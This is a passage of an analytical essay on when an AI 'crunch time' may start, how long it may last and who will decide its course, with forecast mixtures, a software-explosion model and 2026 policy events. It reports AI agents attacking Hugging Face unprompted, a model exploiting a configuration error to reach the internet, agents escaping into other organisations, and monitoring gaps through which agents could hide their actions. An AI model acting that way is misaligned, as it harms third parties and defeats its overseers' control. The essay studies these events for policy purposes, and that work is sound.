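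The 40% is rough because it multiplies the medians of two sets of answers. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. They also give it a 50%, 70% and 30% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 50%, 56% and 12% chances of arrival by 2050, with a median of 50%.

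AI Futures Project forecasts now all assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In August the group realised that some of its forecasters had already been assuming no slowdown, although its published notes implied the opposite. Suppose someone gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance that companies or governments will slow down enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The group wants such a slowdown, so if its warning succeeds, the date it named may pass without the AI it forecast.

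Muehlhauser's range of 2025 to 2060 is conditional in the same way, since *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* assumes a crunch time before 2100. If a reader takes his "most likely" to mean 70% and gives a crunch time this century an 80% chance, the chance of one starting between 2025 and 2060 is 56%. If she gives it a 50% chance instead, the figure falls to 35%.

### Ord's case for a wide distribution

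Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Many intelligent and well-informed people still disagree about AI, even though all of their estimates have changed. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly all of them are wrong. But when two equally capable people disagree, the other person has the better judgment about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

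Many of these experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to reach the level of top human experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker summing up this forecast as anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "4 years", which most listeners would take to mean between three and five.

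Ord adds that in some public arguments the two sides are describing different parts of the same curve. Those who worry about AI talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, while sceptics say that a date 10 or 20 years away is more likely, and both are right on his own curve.

He does not think uncertainty excuses inaction. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't. She also can't wait for certainty, because it may not come until the volcano erupts.

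AI Futures' record in 2026 gives Ord some support. In August the group estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, using the length of task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three dates were similar, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three estimates himself, and each estimate fed into the same larger model, so their agreement was weak evidence. Within three months the group had seen something that was very unlikely under his model.

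Averaging the experts' curves is an obvious way to get a broad distribution, and Ord says one could do a lot worse. But averaging unlike forecasts hides information. If half the experts were sure of 2027 and the other half of 2050, the average would have a median between the two, at a date nobody believed in. Averaging also treats a forecast made in April as though its author had seen November's evidence. And the average doesn't show why people disagree, so readers can't tell from it which observation would settle the question.

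Members of the AI Futures Project have faced the same problem. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader noted that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not converged even as the dates approached, and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. One of the authors agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another reader preferred that forecasters in a group keep their separate views, and would scrutinise the others only if one forecaster clearly did better on predictions that could already be checked.

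Ord's argument about width is convincing, but it doesn't show how much weight each expert deserves, and it is weaker where one expert has seen important evidence that another has not. A combined curve is useful for choices that need a single set of odds, such as how many years to plan for, but it is best used alongside the separate forecasts.

### Combining three forecasts

The forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ord and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel show how the combination works. All three date from spring 2026, and all concern AI that matches or exceeds skilled professionals at most thinking work, though the exact thresholds differ. The method is to average the probabilities at each date, not the median years:

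$$F(t) = w_K F_K(t) + w_O F_O(t) + w_P F_P(t)$$

Here $F_K(t)$ is Kokotajlo's probability that the event has happened by date $t$, $F_O(t)$ is Ord's, $F_P(t)$ is the panel's, and the weights $w$ add up to 1.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term: 28% before January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four after that, and 24% later. Ord's own figures include a 10% chance within three years, about 20% within five, and 50% by 2038. The example uses the panel's corrected figures of 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. It assumes that probability rises in a straight line between these published points, and from zero in 2026 to the panel's 40% in 2050. This assumption probably makes some of the later medians slightly too late.

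| Forecast or mixture | Before 2029 | Before 2033 | Before 2037 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 28% | 63% | 76% | 2030 |
| Ord | 9% | 27% | 44% | 2038 |
| Panel | 4% | 11% | 18% | After 2050 |
| Equal weights | 14% | 34% | 46% | 2039 |
| Half on Kokotajlo, a quarter on each of the others | 17% | 41% | 53% | 2035 |
| Half on Ord, a quarter on each of the others | 13% | 32% | 45% | 2039 |
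| Half on the panel, a quarter on each of the others | 12% | 28% | 39% | 2045 |

Changing the weights moves the median by ten years but the chance of a start before 2029 only from 12% to 17%. Two people who disagree about whether the median is 2035 or 2045 may therefore largely agree on how much to prepare for the next two years.

New evidence can move the early figure much more. In spring, Kokotajlo's curve implied about an 18% chance before 2028, and the equal-weights mixture gave about 9%. Replacing Kokotajlo's 18% with 50%, the middle of the November range, raises the mixture to about 20%. The ends of the range, 35% and 65%, give about 15% and 25%. The November figure still assumes that nobody slows down, so these increases are upper estimates for anyone who expects a slowdown.

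### From the event to the decisions

*Timelines to what?* proposes that people forecast the most important decisions directly, instead of the technology. Some of these decisions will come late, when people who have avoided disaster choose how to use what AI can do. Greenblatt puts most of them noticeably later than the dates he gives for AI capabilities. That makes the middle of the period later, but the start still depends on the earliest decisions that matter.

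One way to estimate the start is to subtract the time a decision needs to take effect from the date when AI R&D is fully automated. The three combined forecasts are for AI somewhat more powerful than full automation requires, so suppose full automation comes a year before the combined date. Work on the three-year law from the earlier example then has to begin four years before the combined date. If the forecasts are weighted equally, the median start for a legislator is about 2035.

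The early part of the curve matters more to the legislator than that median. Her period has already begun if the combined event will happen within four years. At the end of 2026, the equal-weights mixture puts the chance of that at about 25%. The decisions of an AI company's head take effect at once, so only the one-year difference applies, and the chance is about 9%, or about 20% with the November figure. A legislator could therefore accept a median of 2039 for the technology and still have good reason to start drafting now.

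### The 2025–2060 guess today

Muehlhauser's guess fits the forecasts his colleagues were making in 2021. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on reports that disagreed widely. One gave a 13% chance by 2060, based on little more than the age of the field and the effort put into it. Another compared the cost of training AI models with the computing power of the human brain and gave an even chance by 2055. On Karnofsky's overall numbers, if transformative AI arrives before 2100, the chance that it comes by 2060 is 0.50 ÷ 0.67, or about 75%, which is a reasonable reading of "most likely".

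Since then, the early years have gained far more probability than the later ones. The equal-weights mixture gives about 46% by the end of 2036, more than four times Karnofsky's minimum, and about 66% by 2060, compared with his 50%. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years, which is now what many people with long timelines expect.

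With the same four-year shift, the mixture gives about a 14% chance that a legislator's crunch time began before 2025, a 54% chance that it begins between 2025 and 2060, and a 32% chance that it begins later or never. Muehlhauser's range of 2025 to 2060 is still the most likely of the three, though a 35-year range is likely to contain much of the probability. It is a poor guide to planning because a reader might treat 2030 and 2055 as equally likely, when more than half of the probability inside the range now falls in its first eight years.

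## Estimating how long it lasts

Someone who expects a crunch time to start around 2030 also needs to know whether it will be over by 2031 or still going in 2045. Muehlhauser guessed that it would most likely last 2 to 15 years, but he did not say what would end it. The same events can give very different lengths depending on what counts as the end.

### Ways the period could end

The most drastic ending is that control passes irreversibly to AI systems, or to one company or government that gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The period could also end in a stable settlement, such as a treaty on advanced AI that all the main powers have good reason to keep. Or there may be no final event, and the remaining choices about AI gradually become routine.

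All of these can happen in the same history, years apart. In an invented example, legislators start drafting the first laws that matter in 2030. By 2033 an alliance of governments is so far ahead in AI that nobody can displace it. In 2036 the alliance signs a lasting agreement with the other powers on who controls advanced AI, and by 2042 regulators are handling nearly all new questions under established rules. The crunch time lasts 3 years if it ends when control passes, 6 if it ends with the settlement, and 12 if it ends when decisions become routine.

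Which ending matters depends on a person's position. A campaigner outside the alliance lost most of her influence in 2033, but an adviser to one of its governments may still have had his most important work ahead of him. If AI had taken over in 2033 instead, the period would have ended for both of them, because people would have had no important decisions left to make.

People living through crunch time may not know whether it has ended. If a treaty looks stable for ten years and then collapses, the quiet decade was only a lull between two periods of important decisions.

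### Software that improves itself

Estimates of a year or so depend on an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next. Software is the quickest route, since an AI system can improve code and training methods without waiting for new factories. A simple model shows when this process would speed up and when it would die out.

Let $S$ be the quality of AI software and $R$ the total amount of research done on it so far. The model assumes that

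$$S = R^{\,r} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{research speed} \propto S$$

The exponent $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when total research doubles. The assumption about speed means that software twice as good does twice as much research per month.

Doubling $S$ requires $R$ to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. But the software is also twice as good as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so the research goes twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

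$$q = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

When $r$ is above 1, $q is below 1 and each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first takes $T_1$, an endless series of doublings still takes only $T_1/(1-q)$ in total. The table assumes that $T_1$ is 3 months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) | All doublings, including the first |
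|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months | About 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months | About 27.5 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | No limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 74 months | No limit |

These cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 2.1 months if $r$ is 2, 2.7 months if it is 1.2 and 3.6 months if it is 0.8, and measurements of AI progress are seldom precise enough to distinguish these figures. The difference is obvious by the tenth doubling, which takes less than a week if $r$ is 2 and about 14 months if it is 0.8.

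No technology can improve without limit in ten months, so the model must fail at some point. Most obviously, it omits a ceiling on $S$, since a given set of chips can do only a limited amount however good the software is. As software nears the ceiling, improvements become harder to find and $r$ falls. Once $r$ drops below 1, the doublings start getting longer.

The model also ignores the chips and time that experiments need. Better software can propose more experiments, but it doesn't supply the chips to run them, and if a training run takes two months, everything that depends on its result has to wait. But the model also leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed things up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year and could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before it hits limits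 such as power supply. At that rate, it would reach those limits in about six years.

METR's study of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures group to move its forecasts earlier, offers some evidence on how much these bottlenecks matter. Employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. If both figures are right, most of the extra productivity is not speeding up progress, as one would expect if chips or experiments were limiting research.

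But neither figure is solid. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the newest models may not have had time to affect the measured rate of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

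Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to quantify a fuller version of the model. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a central estimate of about 1.2 for $r$ when AI automates AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Values in the lower part of that range would produce no explosion. The paper estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

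These probabilities depend heavily on the ceiling. In a reply to comments, the paper's author said that the ceiling estimates came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, and that they were especially speculative. He agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make a really dramatic explosion more likely. So although Cotra's picture of ten or more years of progress in a year or two is faster than Forethought's central case, it is well within the range of possibilities.

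### Chips, factories and the rest of the economy

AI progress might keep accelerating even if a software explosion ran short of chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two wider feedback loops. In the first, AI improves chip technology as well as software. In the second, called a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also produce the chips. Both could happen even if software progress soon levelled off. They might start more gradually than a software explosion but could still become very fast.

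The full-stack loop requires automating a long chain of production. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that chip factories contain machines that other machines built, and so on down to raw materials. She still thinks that AI better than any human expert could direct robots through the whole process within perhaps a year or two.

The type of explosion affects how the period ends as well as how long it lasts. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. An early and irreversible transfer of control is therefore more likely if software drives most of the progress. If progress depends on mines, factories and power stations in a dozen countries, more governments keep some bargaining power for longer, and a negotiated settlement becomes more plausible.

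Even a very fast software explosion would leave some decisions for later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up much more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Governments might have to decide who controls the best AI systems several years before they have to decide what to do with some of the resulting inventions.

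Many people expect slower change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. On this view, a hospital that could buy an excellent diagnostic system tomorrow would still need years to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Industries would face important decisions one after another, and people could often correct early errors. The process might well take more than 20 years, which is too long to count as a crunch time by Muehlhauser's definition.

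Cotra thinks the two camps start from different periods of economic history. Those who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year throughout the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to 2%. They explain the rise by a loop in which more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. If AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots, a similar loop could run without population growth. Estimates of AI's effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to peak growth of more than 1,000% a year.

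The slow view is most convincing for hospitals, courts and schools, and least convincing for AI companies. A company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without having to persuade customers to adopt it. So for a while, progress could be very fast inside a few companies while change is slow everywhere else.

### Twelve months and fifteen years

Cotra's default of about 12 months is the time from the automation of AI R&D to vastly superhuman AI, while Muehlhauser's 2 to 15 years is the period in which people make the most important decisions. Both estimates can be right about the same events. Suppose AI takes over AI R&D in January 2032 and becomes vastly superhuman a year later. If legislators start work on the relevant law in January 2029, and governments don't agree on who controls the new systems until January 2035, the period of important decisions lasts six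 years, including the one year that Cotra's estimate covers.

That year could still determine what people can achieve in the other five. Cotra's plan to use AI for protective tasks, such as safety research and defences against cyberattacks, needs at least six months to a year in which AI is extremely useful and people can still control it. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable in days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. The plan could also fail even if the period were longer, if the systems were very good at AI research but poor at everything else.

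Cotra would prefer the transition to take 10 to 20 years, with AI development moving forward slowly throughout, because stopping for ten years and then resuming could produce a sudden jump. She also thinks companies can slow down by degrees, by moving any share of their AI labour from making better AI to protective work. Her main worry is that they won't move much. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, in which case a longer transition would achieve less than its length suggests.

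Some people who want faster AI may be aiming for about the same pace as people who want to slow it down, as Wiblin remarked when he interviewed Cotra. She described enthusiasts who expect the benefits of AI to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like to cut that to 35, while people worried about catastrophe expect something like a year and want ten. The two groups disagree about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

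### Whether time bought now costs time later

People make better decisions when they have longer to think. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a very different and much riskier course. But if people can slow AI by only a limited amount, they might do better to save the delay for the most dangerous stage.

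In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman argues that buying time now mostly does not reduce how much time people can buy later. For example, a policy that slows dangerous AI today would make similar policies more likely. This assumes that the first attempt goes reasonably well. An early slowdown that seemed pointless or expensive could turn voters and politicians against another one.

The clearest exception is the lead that the most advanced companies have over their rivals. A company that is 12 months ahead can slow down by up to 12 months in total without losing first place, so if it uses eight of them now, it has four left for when its systems are more dangerous. Stein-Perlman therefore favours slowing AI in ways that preserve the lead. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would use it up, because companies that are behind could keep working until they caught up. Higher prices for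 computing power would slow everyone about equally. Stopping ideas from spreading between companies would mainly slow those that are behind, so the leader would keep more of its lead.

People also have limited time and influence, so they may have to choose between slowing AI now and preparing to slow it later. In both cases, what they give up by acting early is specific enough to estimate, so a general fear of "using up" a slowdown is a weak reason to wait.

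### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading AI companies to slow down. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it to work on alignment. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers.

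He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside the companies, then adds limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democratic countries and eventually worldwide.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying them to learn about later systems' risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Stein-Perlman's reasoning suggests that this is only partly right. Researchers may have had little to learn from the models of 2023, but governments could have used a slowdown to build the institutions that a later slowdown would need. Amodei's own plan now depends on such institutions, including outside evaluators and a way to check that other countries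 comply.

Several critics think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown of the necessary length probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and seek an agreement during the pause.

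In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei answered calls for a full stop by describing stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, and that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this last claim without arguing for it. Much of the dispute about length depends on that claim. An extra year could make a large difference if careful engineering is nearly enough, but might achieve little if the main scientific problems are still unsolved.

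The measures proposed so far would probably lengthen crunch time by less than a year. In the November essay, Amodei suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about 2 months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months, so the interval between the two would grow by very roughly 1.5 to 3 months. The estimated delays are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

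Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is only 14 days. If there are six more generations of models before control is lost, the policy would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, as Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. This is generous, since he assumes no progress during the waits, whereas researchers could continue with older models. In Lifland and his colleagues' model, the delay is about 2 weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher and 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

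A longer slowdown faces political obstacles. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so without Chinese cooperation it can last only as long as their lead over China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If neither government changes its position, companies would have to slow down voluntarily to gain the extra year or two.

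In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow the whole industry down. Amodei's later proposals partly meet this objection, since they would let the government block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. Until such a law passes, the length of any slowdown depends mostly on what a few companies are willing to give up.

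## Estimating who will make the decisions

Even if a few companies determine how long a slowdown lasts, particular people have to stop the training runs, and others may be able to make them do it. Anyone hoping to influence such a decision needs to know who those people are and how soon to reach them. Starting from the decisions and then looking for the people works better than starting from a list of powerful organisations. The White House, for example, took part in at least four important AI decisions in 2026, and different officials mattered each time.

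### From decisions to people

The method is to list the decisions that could change how transformative AI turns out, then ask who can make each one, who can block or delay it, how many people it involves, and how late an outsider can still affect it. People easily forget the last question, but its answer sets the deadline for influencing the decision. For example, someone who wants to shape a summit agreement usually has to do it before the leaders arrive, because officials have drafted the text by then.

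The numbers of people in this table are rough judgements that come from no source.

| Decision | Who can take it | Who can block or delay it | How few people | How late an outsider can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, deploy or pause a model | The company's chief executive and research heads | The board, staff who refuse to do the work, regulators with legal power over releases | 5 to 20 | Until the run or release begins, mostly through insiders |
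| How much AI labour goes to safety | The same executives | The board, but hardly anyone outside | 5 to 20 | At any time in principle, since companies can reassign AI labour quickly |
| Chip exports | The US president and a few departments | Congress, courts, chip firms that lobby, buyers who don't order | 10 to 30 | Even after a rule takes effect, because officials can revise it |
| Binding rules | Legislatures | Party leaders, a governor or president with a veto, courts, a higher level of government | Hundreds to pass a law, sometimes one to stop it | Until the final vote, then through enforcement and lawsuits |
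| International agreements | Heads of government | Either side | Two leaders and 10 to 20 advisers | Until officials finish drafting |
| Response to an incident | Staff on duty, then executives | Executives who overrule the staff | 3 to 10 in the first hour | Only beforehand, by shaping the emergency plan |

Blocking a decision often takes fewer people than making one. A campaigner who wants a state to pass an AI law needs a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, while an opponent may need only the governor's veto. Outsiders have the least access to decisions about a single model or an emergency, which a few employees can make in an afternoon.

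### Decisions inside the companies

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these steps followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability the company's safety policy calls "Critical".

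In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October. It announced the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, too late for the public to object beforehand.

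Outside evaluators had more access than the public but couldn't decide the matter either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

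Anthropic made similar choices. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

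Company leaders made all of these decisions, mainly under pressure from what their own systems had done, and they set the conditions for restarting. OpenAI has since given some of the power to stop to less senior staff. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research staff. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Outsiders can't join a discussion that short, but they could have influenced the rule itself. Its most important feature is that staff must pause the activity if they are still uncertain.

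AI systems also help determine which cases staff see. Automated classifiers check the models' activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If these systems miss a problem, the people with the power to stop it may never get the chance to decide.

The monitoring is rare evidence of how a company divides its resources between progress and safety. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. That is a substantial addition, but it is little guide to the larger choice that worries Cotra, which is how much of its AI labour a company would give to safety. Executives could make that choice one week and revise it the next, and outsiders would probably have no way to notice.

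### The accord and the state laws

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised technical controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee these measures. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and came as calls for regulation were growing.

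The accord is voluntary, so the companies keep most of the power to decide what it means. It doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method for testing models, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. On 3 December, they met the administration's AI task force and accepted deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for adopting minimum standards for their controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An expert with a proposal for what auditors should check therefore had only weeks to get it into the first round, and would have had to persuade the companies more than the White House.

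States have passed their own binding AI laws because Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. Examples from 2026 include Illinois' SB 315 and Connecticut's SB 5. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 even though a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

Utah's attempt failed in the state senate. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February, before the bill failed, the White House wrote to the senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably mattered, since a House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to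 bring the bill back, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

A lawsuit can also delay a law before any judge rules on it. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

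Congress could override all these laws but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of the two members, Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

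Trahan's party has just won both houses of Congress, and in January 2027 it will take over the committees that decide which bills advance. A list of the people who can block federal AI laws that was accurate in October will therefore soon be out of date. Changes like this are easier to plan for than most because election dates are known years ahead.

### The European Commission

The European Commission can require AI companies to answer questions that the White House only requests answers to. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The office sent its first formal questions later that month and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains. It can fine a company with inadequate safeguards €15 million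 or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is greater.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against both, expected to start that month or in January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

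Its reach over training is also disputed. Some lawyers say the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even on that interpretation, the Commission would act only after the escape. A large fine could make companies more careful with the next model, but the Commission still wouldn't decide whether a training run in California goes ahead.

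A researcher might influence the Commission's decisions without working there, because a panel of independent scientists formally advises the AI Office. The panel includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and its advice helped shape the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Chips and the talks with China

The Trump administration changed course on chip exports within a year. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If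 he is right, Chinese buyers decided how much trade took place once American officials had permitted it.

A scandal then increased the pressure for tighter controls. On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips.

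On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from renting chips they couldn't buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with the threshold set at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that Commerce's own export bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau's work. Someone who had spent years building contacts at Commerce might therefore not have known the people who decided what the rule would say.

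The decision also stayed open after the rule took effect on 19 November. The public had 60 days to comment, and members of both parties in Congress were trying to add stricter limits to the annual defence bill. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members directly. A table of formal powers would not have included the president among the people who choose Nvidia's chief executive.

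The talks with China involve even fewer people. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person taking part. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency quoted Xi only on the broader aim of keeping AI under human control.

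An unwritten understanding depends on the people who reached it. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump has two years left in office. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, said that Xi's officials needed to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team. For now, persuading one of those advisers may have more effect than persuading many legislators. A treaty would give more people a say and would be harder for the next president to ignore.

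### Scoring the 2021 list

These cases allow a test of Muehlhauser's guesses about who would make many of the most impactful decisions.

| Named in 2021 | What happened in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
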